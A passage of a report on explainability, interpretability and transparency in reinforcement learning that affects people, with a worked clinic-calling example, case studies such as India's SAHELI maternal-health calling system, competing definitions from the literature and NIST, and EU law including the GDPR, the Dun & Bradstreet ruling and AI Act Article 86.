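# Explainability, interpretability and transparency as design criteria for reinforcement learning that affects people

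## How reinforcement learning works and how it is applied to people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns from the consequences of its own actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many trials it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. The method became famous through board games and video games, but it now also helps decide which mothers a health charity phones, which exercise a pupil gets next and how a chatbot words its replies. Designers of these systems face three demands: to disclose what a system is for and how they built it (transparency), to build it so that a person can follow how it reaches a decision (interpretability), and to give the people concerned an accurate account they can use (explainability). How hard these demands are to meet depends a good deal on how the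 learning works.

### States, actions and rewards

The agent is the system that observes, acts and learns. The state is the information it uses to choose an action. In hospital treatment, according to *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), the state includes a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results, and the action is an intervention such as a dose of fluid or a ventilator setting. The reward usually combines short-term scores of how ill the patient is with the final outcome.

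A policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. For a small problem, it fits into a table with one line per state, which anybody can read. Most interesting problems have far too many states for a table. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) explains that designers use a neural network instead for these problems. The result is usually a black-box policy, which means that a person cannot follow how it works.

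The reward function, which people write, scores each step and so defines what the agent learns to achieve. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, stresses that people also choose the states and actions, and that an agent could learn nothing without those choices. A badly chosen reward can produce a high-scoring policy that nobody wanted. Taylor's examples are a bicycle that rides in circles and a boat that loops to collect points and never finishes its course.

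A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much less later rewards count than immediate ones. With a factor of 0.9 and weekly steps, ten points next week are worth 9 today, and ten points the week after are worth 8.1. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of course notes, interprets the discount either as the ordinary preference for money now over money later or as the chance that the process will stop after any step, which is 0.1 when the factor is 0.9. The second interpretation suits work with people rather well, since patients move away and pupils leave school.

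A Q-value is a single number that gives the total discounted future reward expected from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards.

### The same in formulas

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition model $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The Markov assumption is that the probability of what happens next depends only on the present state and action. This is a strong assumption for people. Someone who has dropped out five times may well differ from someone who has dropped out once, and if that difference matters, the designer has to include it in the state.

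The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ then obeys the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

In words, a state is worth this step's reward plus the discounted average worth of the states that may follow. There is one such equation for each state, and ordinary algebra solves them together. For the best possible policy the equation takes a slightly different form:

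$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

The best policy takes, in each state, the action with the highest $Q^{*}$.

Both equations presuppose that somebody knows the transition probabilities, and with people nobody does at the outset. Reinforcement learning, in the definition of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), finds an approximately optimal policy from interaction with the environment instead of from a fully specified model. One widely used method is Q-learning, for which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule:

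$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

After each step, the agent adds the reward $r$ it received to the discounted value of the state it reached, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the estimate moves. The agent also has to explore by sometimes taking an action it currently rates as inferior, to find out whether the rating is right. When the environment consists of people, these exploratory actions affect some of them.

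### A clinic that phones its patients

Suppose a clinic decides each week whether to phone a patient. The patient is either engaged with the clinic's programme (E) or lapsed (L). Each week that starts in E earns 10 points, each call subtracts 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. All the numbers, including the chances in the table, are invented.

| State | Action | Reward this week | Chance of being engaged next week | Q-value |
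|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged (E) | wait | 10 | 0.8 | 66.25 |
| Engaged (E) | call | 8 | 0.9 | 65.94 |
| Lapsed (L) | wait | 0 | 0.1 | 44.44 |
| Lapsed (L) | call | −2 | 0.4 | 47.50 |

The last column comes from the Bellman equation. Try the policy that phones lapsed patients and leaves engaged ones alone:

$$V(E) = 10 + 0.9\,[0.8\,V(E) + 0.2\,V(L)]$$
$$V(L) = -2 + 0.9\,[0.4\,V(E) + 0.6\,V(L)]$$

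The solution is $V(E) = 66.25$ and $V(L) = 47.5$. We can check whether another policy would do better by changing one action at a time. Phoning an engaged patient gives $8 + 0.9\,(0.9 \times 66.25 + 0.1 \times 47.5) = 65.94$, which is less than 66.25. Leaving a lapsed patient alone gives $0.9\,(0.1 \times 66.25 + 0.9 \times 47.5) = 44.44$, which is less than 47.5. Neither change helps, so the original policy is best.

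The reason is easy to explain. Being engaged next week is worth 18.75 points more than being lapsed, or about 16.9 after discounting. A call raises a lapsed patient's chance of being engaged by 0.3, which adds 5.06 points, more than the 2 points deducted for the call. It raises an engaged patient's chance by only 0.1, which adds 1.69 points, less than the deduction.

That second margin is small. With the same patients, the best policy would phone everybody every week if the designer had set the penalty for a call at 1.6. It would phone nobody if the discount were below about 0.45, because the benefit of a call always comes later than the penalty.

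### Where people meet such systems

In India, the charity ARMMAN has run a large programme very similar to this example. It sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, and its health workers phone some of them to keep them listening. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports that 200,000 mothers are enrolled at any one time and that staff can make about 1,000 calls a week. SAHELI, a system for choosing whom to call, went into service in April 2022. The project behind it ended in summer 2025, and *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 350,000 mothers benefited.

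SAHELI uses the same two states and two actions as the clinic example. A mother counts as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and each engaged week earns a reward of 1. The reward function subtracts nothing for a call, but the number of calls each week is fixed. The system ranks the mothers by the Whittle index, which is the smallest bonus for leaving a person alone that would make calling and waiting equally good. In the clinic example, where each call subtracts 2 points, the index is 5.30 for a lapsed patient and −0.36 for an engaged one. The negative index means that waiting is better for an engaged patient even without a bonus, so a clinic with few staff would use its calls on lapsed patients. This ranking rule is easy to state, but it depends on transition probabilities that a neural network predicts for each mother from registration details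 such as age, education and income. The network was trained on past listening records, and SAHELI does not learn by experimenting on the mothers as it runs.

There is fairly good evidence that the system keeps mothers listening, but less evidence that it improves health. Researchers tested it in a seven-week pilot with 23,003 mothers, with an average of 225 calls a week according to *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021). The system cut the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no such calls. Calling mothers in rotation cut it by 5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a later trial with 9,000 mothers, the cut was 31% when the researchers trained the network directly on the quality of the final decisions, and 10% when they trained it to predict accurately. Interviewers then asked 1,554 respondents about health behaviour. The score for taking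 calcium after the birth was 0.31 in the group with calls and 0.24 in the comparison group. The score for iron was also higher in the group with calls. Verma and colleagues list this among the significant improvements, but its p-value of 0.098 is above the usual 5% threshold.

In teaching, the agent picks the next exercise. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, from January to June 2025. All the students had the same chatbot tutor. A random half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, and for the other half an algorithm chose among four levels of difficulty. The state is how much the student has mastered. Nobody can observe this directly, so the algorithm keeps a running estimate, based partly on a language model's assessment of the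 student's attempts and conversations with the tutor. Among the 770 students analysed, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI help. In an earlier study, a reinforcement learning tutor for mathematics better supported lower performers (Brunskill, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*).

The stakes are higher in treatment, where reinforcement learning is still mostly at the research stage. Perera and colleagues reviewed 246 articles on uses ranging from ventilator settings to drug dosing in sepsis, and identified the opacity of many models as a considerable barrier to clinical use. Automated dosing has reached randomised trials. In one from Chinese hospitals, reported by AJMC (2025), an AI system for adjusting insulin did no worse than senior physicians. The trial was short, and its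 result alone does not show that reinforcement learning is a reliable method for dosing.

Reinforcement learning is further along in commercial recommendation than in public policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Li (2022) lists recommendation at Google, Microsoft's Personalizer service and Meta's ReAgent, a platform for products such as notifications, among the applications that had reached production or service by 2022. In public policy, Whittlestone and colleagues mention managing city resources as a possible use, and *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* describes a proposal, as of January 2025, to allocate scarce vital-signs monitors among mothers in Ugandan maternity wards.

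Most people probably now encounter the results of reinforcement learning through chatbot assistants. Li cites InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI adjusted to what users want, using human feedback. Developers still train assistants with reinforcement learning in 2026. In this training, the action is a piece of text, and the reward may come from people's judgements of earlier answers.

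### Why a policy is harder to understand than a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as CT scans into healthy and diseased. Its designers train it on scans that experts have already diagnosed, so anyone who doubts its answer on one of those scans can compare it with the expert's. A reinforcement learning agent has no such labels. It gets feedback on how things went, but as Li points out, that feedback cannot show whether a decision was correct. In the clinic example, calling a lapsed patient is always the right decision, even though the call fails six times in ten. Not calling is a mistake even when the patient comes back anyway, as one in ten does.

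Measuring what a decision achieved therefore requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. For the health interviews in India, Verma and colleagues had to keep a list of mothers in the control group whom the algorithm would have selected but nobody phoned. Most hospital data include no such group. Perera and colleagues warn that when a learned treatment policy outperforms doctors in a simulation built from old records, it may have found better decisions or it may be a complicated imitation of flawed ones.

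Delayed rewards make it harder, even for the agent, to tell which action produced a benefit. Suppose that all the agent's Q-values start at zero and its learning rate is 0.1. It phones a lapsed patient, who is engaged the week after, the best possible outcome. The reward for the week of the call is still −2, so the update lowers the Q-value of calling to −0.2. The 10 points arrive a week later and raise the Q-value of whatever the agent does then. It takes many rounds for the Q-value of calling to reflect the benefit of the engagement it produced. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and a person reading a log of actions and rewards has the same difficulty.

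One also cannot explain a single decision by itself, because a Q-value depends on both the action and everything the policy will do afterwards. Phoning a lapsed patient this week beats waiting by 3.06 points if the clinic then follows the best policy. If the clinic never phoned anyone again, the same call would beat waiting by 5.30 points, because no later call could make up for skipping it. An accurate answer to "why did you phone me?" therefore has to include the clinic's plans for later weeks.

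Finally, the agent changes the people it learns about, whereas a classifier does not change the CT scans it reads. In the clinic, a third of the patients are engaged in an average week if nobody phones, and two thirds are under the best policy, so records from before the system started describe a different population. The new records are also incomplete. If the agent always follows the best policy, they cover only lapsed patients who were phoned and engaged patients who were not. Nobody can use them to work out what a call does for an engaged patient, which is the comparison where the two actions are closest in value. An agent that keeps exploring would fill this gap, but its policy may also keep changing, and Whittlestone and colleagues note that it may change faster than the people who oversee it can follow.

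## What explainability, interpretability and transparency mean

A patient may want to know what the clinic hopes to achieve with its calls, how the system chooses whom to phone, or why it phoned her this week. Researchers use the words transparency, interpretability and explainability for the answers, but they disagree about which word goes with which question. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers used interpretability like a technical term although it had no agreed meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

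A clinic that orders an "interpretable" system might receive a rule that its nurses can read, or a neural network with a second program that generates explanations of its outputs, because either system would fit a published definition of the term.

### Lipton's three notions

Many later definitions build on Lipton's. He wrote mainly about supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples such as the CT scans, and left reinforcement learning to future work. He distinguished transparency, which means that people understand how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without revealing how it works. He divided transparency into three levels.

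*Simulatability* applies to the whole model and requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The clinic's rule, "call only the lapsed", easily meets this requirement. Lipton noticed that a model can be large and still quick to use. If the clinic replaced its rule with a decision tree that asked ten yes-or-no questions about each patient, a nurse would need only ten answers to find the recommendation for one patient. But a full tree of this depth has 1,024 endings, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Because a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network, Lipton refused to call any type of model interpretable in itself.

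*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation in a model have an intuitive meaning. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and people often read each weight as the strength of that input's influence. Lipton warns that such readings are fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age. If old people get the vaccine more often, vaccination can appear to raise flu risk in a model that leaves out age.

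*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a single solution, even on new data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

Later writers changed the meaning of this last term. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* both apply it to how the finished model produces its output. The 2020 paper's example is a classifier that finds the most similar known case and copies its label. A published deep network arguably meets this newer definition, since anyone can inspect every multiplication between input and output, but it fails Lipton's because nobody can guarantee how its training will turn out.

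### Definitions in reinforcement learning

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) treats interpretability as a passive quality of a model and explainability as an active operation, in which someone applies an external method, usually after training, to gain insight into a model that people cannot follow. On this view, a short decision tree is interpretable, while a program that highlights which patient details most influenced a neural network contributes to explainability. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information* (Milani, Moll and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction. So does the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that when the stakes are high, readable models are preferable to black boxes with added explanations.

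*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) contrasts passive interpretability with active explainability, but uses transparency as another word for interpretability. Its glossary defines interpretability as the ability to explain or give meaning in understandable terms, which sounds active rather than passive. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) calls interpretability "intrinsic explainability", which makes it a kind of explainability.

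Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the single term interpretability. Drawing on dictionary entries, they argue that an explanation conveys a reason, while an interpretation also puts it in a form people can understand. They define interpretability as the ability to generate explanations of a model's decisions and present them so that non-experts understand them and can eventually predict the model's behaviour. A neural network can therefore count as interpretable if it comes with a good enough explanation, whereas Glanois and colleagues would call it explainable but not interpretable. Other authors use the two words as synonyms, and Milani and colleagues complain that many give no definition.

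### NIST's "what", "how" and "why"

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the three terms by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system. Explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, meaning the mechanism behind it. Interpretability can answer "why" the system made the decision and what the decision means to the user in light of the system's purpose.

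NIST refers readers to Broniatowski's 2021 report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on experimental psychology. Broniatowski defines explanation as accurately describing the mechanism that led to an output, and interpretation as relating the output to the system's purpose and to its users' goals and values. This nearly reverses the usage of Glanois and colleagues, who call a model interpretable if a person can follow its mechanism. According to FinRegLab's summary of the report, explanation is more useful to developers, while interpretation is important to users and regulators.

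The clinic's Q-values illustrate the difference. A nurse who learns that calling a lapsed patient scores 47.50 and waiting scores 44.44 has accurate information about part of the mechanism. But she cannot tell whether a gap of 3.06 is large until she also learns that a patient's engaged week earns 10 points. She can then see that the call is worth a little under a third of an engaged week and weigh that against her other work.

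NIST has not defined the three terms consistently. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability to whether the output can support a meaningful decision. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) associates transparency with "what happened", which is narrower than its description a page earlier, covering design decisions, training data, intended uses and who made the decision to deploy. The framework is being revised, according to its web edition.

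Authors also disagree about whether transparency includes the inner workings of a model. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for how people design, test and govern a system, and "interpretability" for how the model functions. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* treats interpretability as part of transparency.

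| Source | A policy that people can follow | A separate account of a policy they cannot follow | Meaning of transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | transparency | post-hoc interpretability | people understand the mechanism |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | interpretability or transparency | explainability | the model is understandable by itself |
| Glanois and colleagues | interpretability | explainability | for a learning algorithm, well-understood properties |
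| Puiutta and Veith | intrinsic interpretability | post-hoc interpretability | replaced by the single term interpretability |
| NIST | explainability | explainability for the mechanism, interpretability for the meaning | information about the system is available |
| Mittelstadt | intrinsic interpretability | post-hoc interpretability | information about design, testing and governance |

### Working definitions

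From here on, transparency means disclosing what a system is for, how its developers built and trained it, and how it changes. A policy is interpretable if a person can follow how it turns a state into an action. Explainability is the ability to give a particular person an accurate, usable account of a decision or behaviour.

This report uses "transparency" in a sense close to Mittelstadt's and "interpretability" in a sense close to that of Glanois and colleagues, with simulatability and decomposability as two ways of achieving interpretability. It separates the three criteria mainly because each requires different work. An organisation can improve transparency by publishing its reward function, without changing the policy. Interpretability requires a designer to choose a readable form for the policy and train it in that form. Explainability requires someone to prepare an account for patients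 and check that it is true. If one term covered two of these tasks, a failed assessment would not show which one still had to be done.

The working definition of explainability borrows from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who define it as the details and reasons that make a model's functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. The definition includes the audience because a nurse and a programmer need different explanations. It also includes the word "accurate" because an explanation can seem clear and still be false. Lipton gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and another to describe the strategy in words. The second model learned from explanations that human players had given, so its sentences could sound plausible without describing how the first model chose its actions.

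Unlike Glanois and colleagues' definition, this definition also covers explanations of readable policies. A patient who gets a call from a nurse needs an explanation even if the rule that prompted the call is simple. That explanation should include both NIST's "how" and its "why". The disadvantage is that designers who follow US guidance will have to translate between the two sets of terms, because part of what NIST calls explainability is called interpretability here.

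### The parts of a reinforcement learning system

Glanois and colleagues argue that asking whether a whole reinforcement learning system is interpretable yields little insight. They examine its parts separately: the inputs, the model of the world, the model of what is desirable (usually the reward function), and the decision-making, including the policy and Q-values. Lipton's concept of algorithmic transparency is a reason to add the learning process to this list. Each part of the clinic's system could take a form that is easy or hard to follow.

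| Part | Easy to follow | Hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | whether the patient took part last week | a score that a neural network computes from phone records |
| Model of the world | a call raises a lapsed patient's chance of engagement from 0.1 to 0.4 | a network that predicts a different chance for every patient |
| Reward function | 10 points per engaged week, minus 2 per call | a network trained to imitate staff ratings of past cases |
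| Policy | "call only the lapsed" | a network that maps hundreds of details to an action |
| Learning process | Q-learning on a table of four Q-values | training of a deep network |

These forms can occur in almost any combination. If a neural network decides who counts as lapsed, "call only the lapsed" is still a readable rule, but a nurse who applies it has to trust the label. The system is simulatable from the label onwards, but it is not decomposable, because the label is an input whose meaning she cannot check.

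SAHELI, the system for choosing which mothers in India to phone, similarly combines a simple ranking rule with a neural network that supplies the probabilities. An analyst who had the probabilities could recompute every mother's rank. But the analyst would have to understand the network to explain why two mothers with the same listening record were ranked differently.

A part can also be missing. Q-learning never estimates transition probabilities, so an agent trained with it could learn the clinic's rule without storing the figure of 0.4. Anyone looking for the predicted effect of a call will find only Q-values, which do not show that effect separately.

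People can understand a learning process well without understanding the policy it produces, and vice versa. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning with a table reaches the correct Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably. Milani and colleagues note that Q-learning with a neural network can settle on a poor solution or fail to settle at all. A designer could still use such a network to find a policy and then write that policy as a short rule, which would be interpretable even if nobody understood the training.

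Someone can understand a policy fully and still not know its long-run effect. The nurse can tell from the rule who will get a call next week, but she also needs the transition probabilities to work out how many patients will be engaged in an average week.

### Why none of the three implies another

Suppose the clinic publishes its rule, "call only the lapsed", but keeps its reward function secret. The policy is fully interpretable, but the clinic has not been transparent about its objective. Nobody can work out the objective from the rule, because the same rule is best for any penalty per call between about 1.64 and 7.30 points, with the other numbers unchanged. Even a patient who could predict every call would not know whether the 10 points for an engaged week stand for better health or for a fee that a sponsor pays the clinic.

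The secret would matter if circumstances changed. For example, if the points are a fee and the sponsor cuts it to less than about 2.7 points per engaged week, a retrained system will phone nobody. The clinic can accurately answer a lapsed patient who asks "why me?" without disclosing any of this, but it can't accurately explain why it phones lapsed patients at all without revealing the secret.

If the clinic uses a neural network and publishes its reward function, training data, code, parameters and a record of each change, the system is transparent but its policy is not interpretable. Mittelstadt distinguishes models whose workings are inaccessible from models whose workings are known but too complex to comprehend, and publication helps only with the first problem. Even a small network with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 2 outputs has 5,634 parameters and needs 5,504 multiplications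 for one decision. At five seconds per multiplication, a nurse with a calculator would need more than seven hours to work out the recommendation for one patient, and she would still not understand the reason for it.

In a third case, a company sells the clinic a system but discloses nothing about it, and each patient receives a well-written message: "We are phoning you because you missed last week's session, and a call often helps people return." If the message is true and the patient can use it, the system meets the explainability criterion for that decision, even though it is not transparent and nobody outside the company can inspect its policy. If the message is false, the system meets none of the criteria, although the patient sees the same words. The three properties are distinct, but an outsider often needs disclosure to find out whether an explanation is accurate. NIST similarly warns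 that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair.

A system can also be interpretable and transparent without being explainable. For example, a clinic might publish its rule and reward function in a technical appendix but give its nurses no explanation to offer a patient who asks why the nurse is calling.

### Are the terms too vague to serve as criteria?

Without an agreed definition of "interpretable", nobody can test the claim that a model is interpretable, and Lipton suspected that such claims were only "quasi-scientific". This is a serious problem for a design criterion, because a requirement excludes nothing if any system can meet it under some definition. The clinic's published network is algorithmically transparent under a literal reading of the 2026 wording, and with good enough commentary it is interpretable by Puiutta and Veith's definition, yet no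 nurse can follow it. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues still considered the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm the biggest challenge for research on interpretable reinforcement learning.

Lipton argued that authors who claim transparency in his sense should state which form they mean and show that the model has it, and that authors who offer post-hoc explanations should name an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. If the claim also specifies an audience, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues insist, it becomes a testable requirement. For instance, the clinic could require that a nurse who sees a patient's record can predict within a minute whether the system will phone, and is right in 19 cases out of 20. Disclosure is easier to test because an assessor can list the items and check whether each is public.

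Researchers have run tests of this kind on mathematical formulas. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable changes. The paper notes that no standard protocol exists for measuring either. Because people often conflate explainability and interpretability, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues set out to measure them separately with psychometric methods in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025).

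This seems enough to answer the objection that the words cannot serve as criteria, but it limits what meeting them shows. A result holds only for the people and task tested, and somebody has to choose the pass mark. People can also predict what a system will do without understanding it. A patient who notices that she gets a call after every week she skips can predict the calls as well as any nurse without knowing what they are for or whether the pattern will continue after the next round of training.

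Reinforcement learning mostly lacks tests of interpretability. Kohler and colleagues knew of attempts to measure interpretability in machine learning generally but of none designed for reinforcement learning, and they found a lack of tools for comparing policies of different types, such as a decision tree and a program. A suitable test would have to cover more than single actions, because a nurse could correctly predict all of this week's calls without knowing that a lapsed patient who gets a call has a six in ten chance of needing another next week.

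## Deciding who needs to understand the system, and what

Any test of understanding needs particular people and a particular question, so it is best to settle both before choosing a learning method. If a clinic discovers after training that its nurses must be able to predict the calls, it may have to train a new policy in a form they can read.

### From people to criteria

The first design step has four parts.

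1. List the people who build the system, work with it, live with its decisions or check it. In most cases they are developers, professional users, affected persons, and auditors or regulators.
2. Write down what each of them has to do, and the question each must be able to answer in order to do it.
3. Assign each question to a criterion. Questions about the system's purpose, construction or history belong to transparency. Questions that require someone to work out what the policy would do in a new situation belong to interpretability. Questions about why the system treated somebody in a certain way belong to explainability.
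4. Describe a correct answer, so that an assessor can recognise one later.

The second part keeps the list short. A nurse may be curious about the learning rate, but nothing she does at work depends on it. For the clinic, the result might look like this:

| Person | What the person has to do | Question | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | find errors before they reach patients | Which patients does the policy treat alike although they differ? | interpretability |
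| Nurse | follow or overrule a recommendation | Whom will the system tell me to phone, and when is it likely to be wrong? | interpretability |
| Patient who gets a call | decide whether to come back | Why are you phoning me? | explainability |
| Patient who gets no call | correct a mistake or ask for a call | Why was I not called? | explainability, plus transparency, since she must first know that a system chooses |
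| Auditor or regulator | decide whether the clinic may continue | What do the points reward, who set them, and which version of the policy ran in a given week? | transparency |

The patient who gets no call is the easiest to forget, because nothing prompts her to ask why. Under the rule "call only the lapsed", the clinic could tell her: "Our records show that you took part last week, and most people who take part carry on without a call. If the records had shown that you missed the session, we would have phoned." If she did miss the session, she would then know that the record is wrong.

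This answer would be false in other circumstances. Suppose 30 patients have lapsed and the nurses have time for 20 calls. All 30 have the same Whittle index, 5.30, so the policy cannot rank them, and something else, such as alphabetical order, determines who gets no call. Or suppose the agent explores by taking the lower-rated action in one decision out of 20. Some lapsed patients then get no call even though a nurse was free, and the accurate answer is that the clinic left them out to learn what happens without a call. Most clinics would be uncomfortable giving that answer, which is a good reason to write it down before letting the agent explore.

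Some would give the patient's question less weight than the nurse's. Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that explanations serve to keep people in control of a decision, so they should go to the person who uses the system and can overrule it. A loan applicant may learn that her ratio of debt to income counted against her, but only someone who knows lending can judge whether the ratio was bad enough to justify a refusal. This argument is fair when applied to judging reasons but less convincing when applied to checking facts, since a patient needs no training to know whether she was at last Tuesday's session. Robbins acknowledges that affected people may need explanations for other purposes, such as contesting an incorrect decision, which is the purpose European law puts first.

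### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The organisation must also tell people that it makes such decisions, even if nobody asks. This matters to the patient who gets no call, because she may not know that a decision was made.

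The leading ruling on what people may ask for is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Its only explanation to her was that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

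The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, however complex the calculation. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case. A national rule that generally excludes access to trade secrets is incompatible with the GDPR.

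The clinic could therefore tell a patient, "If the records had shown that you missed the session, we would have phoned," provided that this is true. This explanation has the form that the Court suggested. Publishing thousands of network parameters would not answer the patient's request.

Whether the GDPR right would cover the clinic's calls at all is less certain. The decision may not be solely automated, since a nurse makes the call. However, Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that the Court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling treated a credit score as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. By analogy, a nurse who phones everyone on the list and nobody else may not take the system outside Article 22. The effect on patients may also not be significant. Missing one call probably isn't, but going months without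 any might be if the programme affects patients' health.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make such a system transparent enough that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions. These duties mainly help the nurse and her employer.

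Article 86 entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, in the wording given by Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the text does not require the decision to be solely automated, so the right can apply even if a nurse makes the final decision. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, with one exception. Annex III includes uses in education and in access to essential public services, but not a dosing system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The third paragraph of Article 86, reproduced by DATUREX (2024), limits the right to cases where EU law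 does not already provide the same right.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties, which include Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is unclear whether Article 86 was postponed too. The original date may still hold, because the European Commission's *Article 86*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, places it in a separate chapter, under remedies. But it would be odd for a right that depends on high-risk status to apply more than a year before the high-risk requirements do. An organisation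 that decides about people would be prudent to prepare its answers now.

### What the law leaves open for a system that keeps learning

In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed a list of other scores from the six months before and after her own, all produced by the same calculation rule, so that she could check Dun & Bradstreet's information against them. The Court of Justice did not include this list in its answer, and the case did not require it to consider a system that learns. A system that retrains every week would have used about 52 rules in that year, so two patients with identical records could have received different treatment even if each week's rule was consistent.

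The words "actually applied" suggest that the organisation has to explain the policy that made the decision, even if it has since replaced that policy. The clinic can do so only if it keeps every version of the policy and the record the system used. The ruling does not specify how long to keep them. Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions to describe changes that the provider determined in advance, but it's not obvious how a provider should describe a change that depends on how future patients respond.

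The Court's suggestion about different data also fits a learning system less well. Suppose the clinic phones a lapsed patient in March but not in September, although her record is the same in both months. The difference could have come from other patients' responses. Suppose these led the agent to lower its estimate of how much a call raises a lapsed patient's chance of being engaged, from 0.3 to less than about 0.08. The best policy would then be to phone engaged patients instead of lapsed ones, because preventing lapses would matter more once calls did little to reverse them. An accurate explanation would have to mention what the system had learned from other patients. The ruling's reference to all relevant information about the procedure is broad enough to include this, as well as exploration, but no court appears to have decided the point.

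Article 15 also entitles people to know the expected consequences of a decision. For the clinic, these include what the policy will do in later weeks. If the system keeps learning, an explanation can cover only its current plan, so it should include the date of the next update.

### Is it a mistake to demand understanding?

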